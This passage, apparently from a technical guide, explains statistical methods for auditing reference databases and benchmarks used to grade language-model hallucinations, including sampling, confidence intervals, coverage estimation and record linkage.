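Facts about one entity are often right or wrong together, so checking several of them gives less information than checking the same number across different entities. If someone has merged two people's records, half of the merged record may be wrong, and checking a fifth fact from it adds little to the first four. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts checked per entity and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five facts and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 1,000 checked facts give about as much information as 556 independent ones. Marchesin and Silvello found that ignoring the design effect can make intervals much too narrow.

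A method can therefore save time per fact without saving time overall. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) audited links between biomedical texts and standard vocabularies and estimated that clustering cut annotation time by 29 percent for a given number of links. But they checked 2,749 links to get a margin of error of 4.7 points. By the formula above, a simple random sample of about 134 links would have given the same margin at 95 percent confidence.

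### Sampling by type of fact

Stratified sampling divides the facts into groups, called strata, and takes a separate sample from each. The auditor weights each stratum's error rate by the stratum's share of the database and adds the results. Suppose 90 percent of the facts are in stable fields such as birthplace, of which 1 percent are wrong, and 10 percent are in changeable fields such as current employer, of which 20 percent are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 percent.

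Sampling the worse stratum more heavily gives a more precise overall estimate. With 1,000 checks, a simple random sample has a margin of 1.04 points. Dividing the checks in proportion to the strata, 900 for the stable fields and 100 for the changeable ones, reduces the margin only to 0.98. A split of 700 and 300 reduces it to 0.80. The extra checks also give a usable estimate for the changeable fields, which an evaluator may want to leave out of the test.

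The auditor has to form the strata before knowing their error rates, by guessing which facts are more likely to be wrong. When Gao and colleagues sorted the facts of a sports graph using the true labels, which a real auditor wouldn't have, annotation time fell from 1.85 hours to 1.04. Grouping the same facts by the size of the entity's record made no real difference. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) had language models predict which facts were correct and used the predictions only to form strata, which reduced annotation effort by 11 to 54 percent. People still checked the sampled facts, so wrong predictions make the audit less efficient but don't bias the result.

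For a database like Wikidata, it would also make sense to stratify the sample by where the data came from. A faulty import can put the same error into thousands of records about unrelated people, and an auditor who samples by entity could easily miss the pattern.

### Having two people judge each fact

Annotators make mistakes, and even rare ones can distort the measured error rate of a good database. Suppose that 3 percent of facts are wrong and the annotator catches all of them but also marks 1 percent of the correct facts as wrong. The measured error rate will be 3.97 percent and, as in a hallucination test, a larger sample won't remove the bias.

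In an audit, two people usually judge each fact independently and then settle their disagreements. This works best if they look up the value before seeing the one in the database, since someone who has just read "1970" may accept a doubtful source that gives the same year.

The auditor should record how often the two annotators agreed before they discussed anything. The percentage of agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who each marked a random 3 percent of facts as wrong would still agree on 94 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the observed agreement and b is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would be zero for these two people and 1 for two who always agreed.

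### Reporting an interval

Textbooks usually give the 95 percent interval for a share p as the Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when p is close to 0 or 1, as it will be for any database good enough to serve as a reference. If an auditor checks 30 facts and finds no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the database were certain to contain no errors.

The problem is worse for auditors who check facts in batches and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Marchesin and Silvello simulated such audits, with a minimum of 30 checks, on a graph that was 99 percent accurate. About three-quarters of random samples of 30 contain no errors at that accuracy, so most audits stopped after 30 checks with an interval of zero width. Only 20 percent of the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy, compared with 82 percent on a graph that was 91 percent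 accurate.

They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an auditor checks 30 facts and finds no errors, the interval for the error rate is 0 to 11 percent. With 100 facts and no errors, the upper limit is still 3.7 percent. If the auditor finds 30 errors in 1,000 facts, the interval is 2.1 to 4.2 percent. These calculations assume a simple random sample. For a clustered sample, n should be the number of checks divided by the design effect.

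In *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025), Marchesin and Silvello object to confidence intervals in general. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated audits, but most people run one audit and want to know how likely its interval is to contain the true value. A Bayesian credible interval gives that probability, provided one accepts a prior, which specifies how plausible each error rate was before the audit. Their algorithm tries several priors and stops as soon as one gives a narrow enough interval, which cut annotation costs by up to 47 percent. In the example with 30 errors in 1,000 facts, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives almost the same range as Wilson's formula. Neither method accounts for annotators' mistakes.

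### An audit of 16 question sets

Many tests use fixed sets of questions with answers taken from a knowledge graph. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues inspected more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 such sets and reported that only 57 percent were correct on average (*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, 2025). Two of the sets, WebQSP and CWQ, are standard in research on systems that answer questions using a graph, and about 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 used one or both.

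Zhang and colleagues followed several of the steps above. They drew random samples of 100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the other datasets. Two annotators with experience in the field judged each question-answer pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The table adds Wilson intervals to some of the results.

| Question set | Pairs checked | Correct | 95% interval |
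|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | 60 | 98.7% | 91–100% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | 60 | 45.0% | 33–58% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% | 20–42% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% | 12–32% |

The samples are large enough to show that FreeBaseQA is much better than MetaQA, but not to rank WebQSP, CWQ and Dynamic-KGQA. The published figures also contain small discrepancies, which don't change the overall findings. The percentages in the full table average 56, not 57, the text gives 25 percent for MetaQA, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 98.7 percent.

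The percentages are harder to interpret because they count several kinds of fault. Some of the faulty pairs have a wrong answer. For example, WebQSP gives 1984, the year of Michael Jordan's debut, as the year he returned to the NBA, instead of 1995. Some have an outdated answer, such as Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru. Others list only some of the valid answers. In the rest, the question itself is flawed. One question in WebQSP is what George Wilson does for a living, without specifying which George Wilson, and another is what to do today in Atlanta with kids.

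The annotators assessed the clarity of each question, its answer, and any database query behind the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute WebQSP's low score to both inaccurate answers and poor questions. They publish only one percentage for each dataset, so readers can't tell how much each problem contributed.

Even the wrong answers don't necessarily come from errors in the graph. One set includes a question about whom Bill Clinton's daughter is married to, with the answer "Chelsea Clinton". The graph may well have had the right husband, and whoever wrote the question or the query picked the wrong person. So it would be a mistake to use 43 percent as the error rate of Freebase or Wikidata in the formulas for wrong records.

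Zhang and colleagues built a new question set from Wikidata, and their results suggest that the way a question set is built affects its accuracy more than the underlying graph does. A language model wrote the questions, and a program ran each query against Wikidata to confirm the answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected 300 of the 10,787 question-answer pairs and found that 96 percent were accurate (95 percent interval, 93 to 98). The set is probably more accurate than Wikidata as a whole, because its questions start from topics on a list of important Wikipedia articles.

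An audit would be more useful to evaluators if the annotators recorded the cause of each fault. Wrong values in the graph, wrong queries, outdated answers and bad questions need different repairs, and only some of these faults would affect another test that used the same graph.

### Answers that go out of date

A database keeps changing after an audit. Gao and colleagues treat each batch of new facts as a new stratum, check a sample of it and reuse the labels from earlier audits. This saved up to 80 percent of the cost, but they consider only additions. A fact that was correct in the last audit can become false without anyone editing it, so auditors also need to recheck old labels in fields whose values can change.

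Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated five popular sets of factual questions had become. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose correct answer can change. The researchers' program searched the web in July 2025 for the current answer to each one, and a language model then judged whether it matched the stored answer. Their first measure, the dataset drift score, is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the two answers differ. It ranged from 24 to 64 percent across the five sets.

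Most questions aren't time-sensitive, so the share of all questions with an outdated answer is much smaller. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, share of time-sensitive | Outdated, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
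| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The retrieved "current" answers also contained errors. Three annotators reviewed 105 of them and found 89.5 percent accurate, with a kappa of only 0.58. At that error rate, many stored answers that are still valid will look outdated. If 10.5 percent of the retrieved answers for Natural Questions were wrong and none of these matched the stored answer, a drift score of 24 percent would correspond to true drift of about 15 percent.

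The BoolQ score looks doubtful for another reason. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so "current" answers chosen by coin flip would have differed from the stored ones only about half the time. It is hard to believe that 64 percent of the answers really reversed in six years, and a problem in comparing the answers seems more likely.

The second measure, the evaluation misleading rate, is the share of time-sensitive questions for which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong against the stored one. For GPT-4o-mini, it was between 17 and 24 percent on the five sets. On Natural Questions it was 24.1 percent, almost equal to the drift score of 24.2. These figures probably reflect inconsistency in the model that compared the answers, which may, for instance, have accepted a paraphrase in one comparison and rejected it in another. If they were accurate, GPT-4o-mini would have given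 the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed but to only about 17 percent of those whose answer had not, since it gave the current answer to 37 percent of all the time-sensitive questions.

The misleading rate counts only the true answers that a test marks wrong. Some models give an outdated answer that matches the stored one, and the test marks them right. The third measure, the temporal alignment gap, takes account of both. It is the share of a model's answers that match the current facts minus the share that match the stored answers. If every answer that doesn't match counts as a hallucination, then

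measured rate − true rate = (1 − share matching stored) − (1 − share matching current) = temporal alignment gap

so the gap is the bias that outdated answers cause in the hallucination rate on these questions. About 70 percent of the gaps that Jiang and colleagues calculated were positive, meaning that the stored answers made the models look worse than they were.

The gap can change sign when a model reads old text before it answers. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question. On time-sensitive questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 points with them. The gap became negative because the model repeated outdated facts that the stored answers shared. As a share of all BoolQ questions, the bias went from about +0.4 to −1.7 points.

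### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Auditors can also check a source for internal contradictions, which doesn't require an outside standard. Semnani and colleagues randomly sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia as of November 2024. A program based on a language model then searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample (99 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0 percent).

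In one example, from a separate set of claims, one article says François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. In a larger collection of contradictions, 55 percent involved numbers, and 23 percent involved numbers that differed by just one, often years. A grader that requires exact dates will produce false verdicts on many of these.

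The 3.3 percent is a lower limit on contradictions, since the program may have missed some, but not on errors, because the sampled statement in a conflicting pair may be the true one. If each conflict involved one true and one false statement, and the two were equally likely to be sampled, about 1.6 percent of facts would be both contradicted and false.

The number of errors found by comparing articles is not an upper limit on the number in the database. If only one article gives a person's birth date, or every article repeats the same wrong date, the comparison finds no contradiction. This method therefore misses the widely copied errors that models are most likely to share.

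Contradictions also affect tests that use Wikipedia as evidence. FEVEROUS is a set of claims that people labeled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3 percent of its supported claims conflict with other text in Wikipedia, so an annotator who opened a different article could have labeled them "refuted".

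## Missing records and fields

An audit of recorded values can't reveal what a database leaves out. A whole record may be missing, as when Wikidata has no entry for a provincial judge, or a record may have an empty field. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reported that the older knowledge graph Freebase had no birthplace for 71 percent of the people in it. A field may also hold only some of its valid values. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a small example database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenships. It also has only 2 of the 37 awards they suppose she received.

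An empty field can be correct, as when an unmarried person's record lists no spouse. In OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, 64 percent of records contain no references, according to *OpenAlex* (2025). Some of those documents cite nothing. Others cite earlier work, but OpenAlex drops references to documents it doesn't index. A grader checking whether one paper cites another would see the same empty list in both cases.

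### Closed and open worlds

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the database is considered false. This suits a company's staff list or a sports league's list of players, because everyone who belongs has an entry. Razniewski and colleagues note that most large knowledge graphs are not expected to be complete, so they rely on the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is considered unknown.

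Neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption works well for grading on its own. A closed-world grader marks a true claim as false wherever the database has a gap. A strictly open-world grader can never mark a claim as false, because the database might be missing the entry that supports it. If Curie's record gives 1867 as her birth year and a model answers 1880, this grader can reject the answer only if it also has a rule that a person has one birth year.

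A common compromise is the partial completeness assumption. If a field has at least one value, the grader treats it as complete, and if it has none, the grader treats the answer as unknown.

| Gap | True claim | Closed world | Open world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | A certain judge was born in Lyon | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| Empty field | The same, but the judge has a record | False | Unknown | Unknown |
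| Incomplete list | Marie Curie was a French citizen | False | Unknown | False |

In experiments that Razniewski and colleagues review, the compromise did very well for birthplace and gender, but whether someone had more spouses than the database listed remained hard to predict. An evaluator can therefore choose a rule for each field. Some sources also mark particular lists as complete, as IMDb does for the casts of some films. A name's absence from such a list is good evidence that the claim is false.

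The choice of rule can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. In *Beyond Questions*, the evidence contradicted only 11.5 percent of the model claims that the judge did not mark as supported, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. A closed-world grader would count all of these claims as hallucinations, nearly nine times as many as a grader that counts only contradictions.

Models also name many real things that Wikidata lacks. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base built by asking GPT-4.1 for facts about one entity, then about the entities in its answer, and so on until it covered 6.1 million. Checks on a sample confirmed that 85.3 percent of the entities exist, but only 43 percent were in Wikidata. A closed-world test would have treated the other 57 percent as invented, although at least 42 percent of the sample was real but missing from Wikidata. *Enabling LLM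 Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for an earlier version built from GPT-4o-mini, with 74 percent confirmed and 37 percent in Wikidata. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that Wikidata lacked 36.8 percent of the entities sampled from a later version built with GPT-5.1. These methods reach far more obscure entities than most tests do.

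### Gaps can reverse a ranking

Researchers who train models to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph have a similar problem. They hide some known facts and score each model by how highly it ranks them, usually treating every other answer as false. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, give the example of a model asked which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The hidden answers were swimming and sailing. The model ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping above them, and the test counted all four as mistakes, though they were in the Games. The model scored 20 percent on the original answer list and 82 percent after Yang and colleagues added the missing sports.

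They then generated an artificial family tree, so that they knew every true fact, and removed some facts at random before scoring the models. With a quarter of the facts missing, some stronger models scored lower than weaker ones. Using more questions can reduce this risk when the gaps are random, but the number needed grows quickly as the difference in accuracy between models shrinks. In one of their calculations, telling two models apart took at least 1,140 questions when their accuracy differed by 5 percentage points, and 28,500 when it differed by 1 point.

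Adding questions doesn't help if the gaps in the database are related to what a model knows. Of two equally strong models, the one that does better on the missing facts will tend to score lower. In a closed-world hallucination test, a model that volunteers true but obscure details would be at the same disadvantage.

### The range that gaps leave open

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims. The database supports 700, contradicts 50 and has no entry for 250. Excluding the 250 claims with no entry gives a hallucination rate of 50/750, or 6.7 percent. Counting them as false gives 300/1,000, or 30 percent.

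If the other verdicts are right, the true rate is between 5 percent, if all 250 claims without an entry are true, and 30 percent, if they are all false. The width of this range is the share of claims without an entry, so grading more claims won't narrow it. The 6.7 percent figure assumes that claims without an entry are false as often as claims with one.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web links in models' answers worked. They had to decide how to count links to Reddit, which limits automated requests. These made up 18.2 percent of the 83,736 links from GPT-5.1. The failure rate was 8.5 percent if all the Reddit links were counted as working, 10.4 percent if they were left out, and 26.7 percent if they were all counted as dead. Rao and colleagues chose the first figure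 after opening some of the links by hand.

### Checking a sample of the claims not found

An auditor can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the claims not found. If 15 of 50 sampled claims are false, about 75 of the 250 should be, which gives a hallucination rate of (50 + 75)/1,000, or 12.5 percent. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval of 19 to 44 percent for the share of the 250 that are false, so the overall rate is probably between 9.8 and 15.9 percent, a range of about 6 points instead of 25.

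It helps to record why each lookup failed. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 links that their tool couldn't classify, and found that 11 percent were dead. The share was 0.3 percent where the site had refused access and 47.7 percent where the connection had failed. An auditor who knew this would spend most of the checks on failed connections.

An evaluator can't safely reuse the result of such an audit in another test. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the same program to look up references from published papers and from language models. It flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in the papers, but people who searched for the flagged references by hand confirmed only 29 percent as invalid. It also failed to match 166,876 references from 13 models, and 98 percent of a random sample of 400 of these were invalid. Most of the flagged references in the papers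 were real works or websites because the papers contained so few false references. The same should happen with language models as they improve. If all of a model's claims were true, every claim not found would be due to a gap in the database or a failed lookup.

Some claims will remain unresolved even after a careful search, since nobody can prove that an obscure pamphlet never existed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail to find it and it contains verifiably fabricated details. The auditor should report the hallucination rate as a range instead of treating unresolved claims as true. If the 50 sampled claims include 15 false, 30 true and 5 unresolved ones, the estimated rate is between 12.5 and 15 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

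### Estimating coverage from two databases

A reference database's coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a list of everything the database lacks. Statistical agencies face the same problem when estimating how many people a census missed. Their standard method, dual-system estimation, compares two lists. Biologists count fish in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

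Suppose database A holds 900 works, database B holds 800, and 750 are in both. A therefore has 750/800, or 93.75 percent, of B's works. If it has the same share of all works, then

estimated total = works in A × works in B / works in both = 900 × 800 / 750 = 960

By this estimate, A covers 94 percent of all works and B covers 83 percent. Together they hold 950 works, so about 10 are in neither.

The method needs several assumptions, which Zhang's *A Note on Dual System Population Size Estimator* sets out for lists based on administrative data. One is that the evaluator can link the two lists without errors. If the linking program misses 30 of the 750 shared works, the estimated total rises to 1,000 and A's estimated coverage falls to 90 percent.

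The estimate also assumes that the records describe real works. If 40 of B's records are for works that don't exist, and A has none of them, A holds 750 of B's 760 real works, or 98.7 percent. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found one such record, a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that was never published. Stats NZ's *Dual system estimation combining census responses and an admin population* adjusts its population estimates for both missed matches and people who shouldn't be on the list.

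The method also gives wrong estimates when some works are more likely than others to be in both databases. For example, two databases might each hold 90 percent of 500 well-known works and 40 percent of 500 obscure ones. If they choose works independently within each group, each holds 650 works and they share 485. The formula then gives a total of 871 works instead of 1,000, and coverage of 75 percent for each database instead of 65. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answer.

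A better remedy is to make the second list a random sample. Dunne (2020) explains in a thesis on population estimates that the method can use an administrative list as long as everyone has an equal chance of being on the other list. For a bibliographic index, an evaluator could choose journals and issues at random, copy titles from their printed contents pages and look them up. If the index has 184 of 200 titles, its coverage of those journals is about 92 percent.

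### When one database feeds the other

Dual-system estimation overstates coverage if one database copies from the other. Suppose 1,200 works exist and A holds 900 of them. B finds 200 works independently, of which 150 are also in A, and then imports another 600 from A. B now has 800 works, 750 of them shared, as in the first example. The formula again gives a total of 960 and puts A's coverage at 94 percent, when it is really 75 percent. If the evaluator removes the 600 imported records, the calculation becomes 900 × 200 / 150, which gives the correct total of 1,200.

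OpenAlex takes in the article details that publishers deposit with Crossref when they register identifiers called DOIs, so the two databases aren't independent. *Beyond openness* (2025) suggests that OpenAlex lacks DOIs for many Chinese articles partly because registration agencies in China offer no open service comparable to Crossref's. Published figures for the share of OpenAlex records that come from Crossref are hard to find, so an evaluator can't easily correct for the copying. A dual-system estimate from these two databases is therefore best treated as an upper limit on their coverage, and searching both is less thorough than searching two independent indexes.

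The UK Statistics Authority's *Coverage estimation for admin based population size estimation* (2025) recommends investigating methods that use more than two lists. With a third list, statisticians can account for some of the dependence between the other two, but a third index that also imports from Crossref would add little.

Large audits suggest that bibliographic indexes cover most of what researchers cite. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from papers and searched for them in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. At first 4.9 percent had no match. Removing websites and other non-academic sources lowered this to 2.33 percent, and repairing badly extracted titles lowered it to 1.54 percent. Some of the remaining references were invented, so the index probably covers more than 98 percent of academic references.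 Its coverage of distinct works is probably lower, because a frequently cited paper counts every time someone cites it.

An index that reliably shows whether a paper exists can still be a poor reference for other fields, such as where its authors worked. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex covered the publications well, but its records of authors' institutions appeared less precise than those in Scopus, a commercial index. Both databases had errors when checked against the published articles.

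### Gaps where models make mistakes

Databases tend to have gaps where models also lack knowledge. Obscure people attract few editors and appear in few training documents. Recent events may be missing from both the database and the training text. Wikidata's uneven coverage, which Robertson and colleagues acknowledge, particularly affects non-English entities, and OpenAlex often lacks volume, issue and page numbers for Chinese articles. However, OpenAlex covers African publications more extensively than its main commercial rivals do, according to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025).

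Models' errors follow a similar pattern. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Niimi in which GPT-4.1 mostly invented the details of papers with fewer than about 100 citations but recalled those of papers with more than about 1,000 almost word for word. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 28 percent of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99 percent of those they dated to 2025.

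Rates for different subjects or languages can therefore confuse the model's errors with the database's gaps. If a closed-world grader makes no other mistakes, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is k, the share of true claims that the database covers. With a true hallucination rate of h, the equation for the measured rate then becomes

measured rate = 1 − k(1 − h)

A measured rate of 46 percent could come from a model that errs on 10 percent of claims and a database that covers 60 percent of the true ones. It could also come from a 40 percent error rate and 90 percent coverage.

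Published differences between academic fields offer a way to test how much this matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports hallucination rates of 26.6 percent for language processing and AI, 39.4 percent for biomedicine, 41.8 percent for climate science and 50.1 percent for structural engineering. It attributes the order to how well each literature is represented in training data, but better database coverage could produce the same order. The program looked up all 69,557 citations and counted the 29,028 without a confident match as hallucinated. (The 40,529 "verified" citations are the ones it matched, not the only ones it checked.)

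If the models were equally accurate in every field, coverage of structural engineering would have to be about a third lower than coverage of language processing to explain the difference. Missing records are unlikely to have had that large an effect. A language model with web search checked 75 citations that had no close match and judged 8 of them real. If that share is typical, missing records affected only about 2 percent of the real works the models cited. However, the paper gives no separate results for each field, and its strict matching rule also rejected many real works that did have records.

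Zhao and colleagues provide a stronger test by comparing papers with older ones from the same collection. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022. They attribute that baseline to database gaps and matching errors, and count only the later increase as hallucination. By August 2025 the increase had reached 1.91 percent of references on SSRN, which hosts social science, law and humanities papers, compared with 0.39 percent on arXiv and 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, a server for biology. Constant database gaps can't explain these differences, because they are subtracted with the baseline. Delays in indexing the newest works might explain part of the increase, but within arXiv the rate was higher in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

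The closed-world assumption could have badly distorted such a comparison for the web links that Rao and colleagues tested. Failure rates ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology, and architecture had one of the lowest rates. But websites refused access to 21 to 25 percent of the architecture links, depending on the model. Counting refusals as dead links would have raised architecture's rate above 21 percent, although the browser check suggests that nearly all of the refused links lead to working sites.

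### Weighting and imputation

Survey statisticians often use weighting to compensate for people who don't respond. An evaluator can do the same for claims that have no entry in the reference database. Suppose the 1,000 claims from the earlier example include 600 about well-known entities and 400 about obscure ones.

| Entities | Claims | With an entry | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
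| Well known | 600 | 570 | 20 (3.5%) | 30 |
| Obscure | 400 | 180 | 30 (16.7%) | 220 |

Obscure entities account for 40 percent of all claims but only 24 percent of claims with an entry, so dropping the claims without one gives a hallucination rate of only 6.7 percent. Weighting the remaining claims to restore the original proportions gives 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 16.7, or 8.8 percent.

The weighted estimate is still well below the 12.5 percent from the audit. Weighting assumes that, within each group, claims are false equally often whether or not the database has an entry. Here it implies that 15 percent of the claims without an entry are false, while the audit found 30 percent. The assumption fails whenever a model invents entities, because an invented judge has no record, and claims about real judges don't show how often claims about an invented one are false. Weighting also becomes unreliable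 if a group has very few graded claims, and impossible if it has none.

Imputation means filling in a likely verdict for each claim not found. If an evaluator uses the average for the claim's group, the result is the same 8.8 percent. More information about each claim could improve the predictions. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the program found a match for 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model cited and 95.6 percent of those that at least three models cited. But famous works are more likely both to appear in several models' answers and to have a database record, so a program trained on these verdicts would partly predict database coverage instead of truth. A better training set would be claims not found that people have since checked.

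Treating imputed verdicts as real ones also makes the reported interval too narrow. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the missing verdicts several times, using random draws from the predicted probabilities. It then adds the variation between the resulting rates to the sampling error. The method accounts for uncertainty in the predictions but does not correct bias in them. For example, if a language model supplies the missing birthplaces, it may make some of the same errors as the model under test in every round.

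## Matching a claim to the right record

Matching a claim to the wrong record, or missing the right one, can produce a wrong verdict even when the model and the database are both correct. A shared identifier, such as an article's DOI, makes matching easy. But models mostly write names and titles, and a name like Robert Smith may not be enough to identify someone, as Scheuren and Winkler (1993) point out in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*. The grader then has to combine several weaker clues.

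### Adding up the evidence for a match

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) describes a method for judging whether two records are about the same person. The method compares the records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records are about the same person. Misspellings and name changes keep m below 1. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records are about different people. An agreement gets a weight of log₂(m/u), a disagreement gets log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), and a missing value gets zero.

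Suppose a model writes that the Canadian chemist Mary Smith was born in 1921, and the grader needs her record to check the year. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Field | m | u | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname: Smith | 0.96 | 0.0075 | +7.0 | −4.6 |
| First name: Mary | 0.96 | 0.015 | +6.0 | −4.6 |
| Occupation: chemist | 0.80 | 0.0125 | +6.0 | −2.3 |
| Nationality: Canadian | 0.96 | 0.03 | +5.0 | −4.6 |

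Since u is roughly the share of records with that value, rare values count for more. A surname found in one record in 100,000 would add 16.6 points instead of 7. The total score is the sum of the weights.

| Record in the database | Total |
|---|---|
| Mary Smith, chemist, Canadian | 24.0 |
| Mary Smith, no occupation given, Canadian | 18.0 |
| Mary Smith, novelist, Canadian | 15.7 |
| Molly Smith, chemist, Canadian | 13.4 |
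| John Smith, chemist, British | 3.8 |

The method uses two thresholds. The program accepts pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. With thresholds of 20 and 10, it would accept the first record, reject the last, and send the other three to the reviewer. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review.

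Skipping the review can lead to a wrong match. If the database lists the chemist only under "Molly", a program that takes the highest-scoring record will choose someone else, such as the novelist.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, so that two different people who share a surname are no more likely than others to share a nationality. But two different people named Smith are slightly more likely than others to both be Canadian, so the totals above overstate the evidence. Fellegi and Sunter believed that the method would still work well if the records contained enough identifying information. Scheuren and Winkler caution that its performance depends heavily on good estimates of the probabilities.

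The thresholds should also depend on the size of the database. In a database of 10 million people, about 34 of the wrong people would match the claim on both names and nationality by chance. Requiring occupation to match too reduces the expected number to 0.4.

Comparing every pair of records is impractical in large databases. Two files with 100,000 records each would require 10 billion comparisons, so programs usually compare only records in the same block, such as those with similar-sounding surnames. They miss any match in a different block, however well the other fields agree. Similarly, a grader that looks only at the first few results from a search engine misses any matching record further down.

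### How a wrong link changes the verdict

A missed match has the same effect as a missing record, while the effect of a false match depends on what the wrong record contains.

| Claim | Right record | Wrong record | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supported | Usually contradicted | Not found |
| False | Contradicted | Usually contradicted | Not found |

Suppose a chemist and a novelist are both named Mary Smith, and the chemist was born in 1921 and the novelist in 1934. If the model correctly gives 1921 for the chemist but the grader opens the novelist's record, the grader will mark the claim "contradicted". If the model confuses the two women and gives 1934, the grader using that same record will mark the claim "supported". The shared name can cause both the model's mistake and the grader's, so the two may occur together more often than they would by chance.

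Suppose a share f of claims link to the wrong record, whether or not they are true, and the wrong record contains the model's answer with probability v. If the measurement has no other faults and the true hallucination rate is h, then

measured rate = (1 − f)h + f(1 − v)

If the true hallucination rate is 2 percent, the grader matches 5 percent of claims to the wrong record, and v = 0.01, the measured rate is 6.9 percent. Most of the counted hallucinations come from those false matches.

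A grader can match a claim to the wrong record if it uses the field it is checking to choose the record. Suppose the model wrongly gives the chemist's birth year as 1934, and the grader includes birth year in the match score, with m = 0.96 and u = 0.01. Agreement then adds 6.6 points and disagreement subtracts 4.6. The chemist's score falls from 24.0 to 19.4, while the novelist's rises from 15.7 to 22.3, so the grader links the claim to the novelist and marks it as supported. Without the birth year, the grader would have linked the claim to the chemist and caught the error.

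Sometimes the model's answer doesn't specify which Mary Smith it means. A lenient grader might accept a birth year that fits any of them. If there were 20 women with that name, born at random over a century, this grader would accept a randomly chosen wrong year from that century about 18 percent of the time.

Blackwell and Rogers (2021) explain in *Longitudinal linkage of administrative data; design principles and the total error framework* that setting the thresholds involves a similar trade-off. A stricter rule makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The two kinds of error can cancel out in the measured rate, but the individual verdicts are still wrong.

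### One set of citations, two thresholds

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M.Z. Naser used a simpler score to grade 69,557 citations from ten models. The models had to list at least eight papers on each of 101 topics. Some prompts asked for influential papers and others for recent ones, with three repetitions of each. A further set of prompts asked the models to choose papers from a list.

A program extracted the citations, searched for them in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored possible matches from 0 to 100:

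score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

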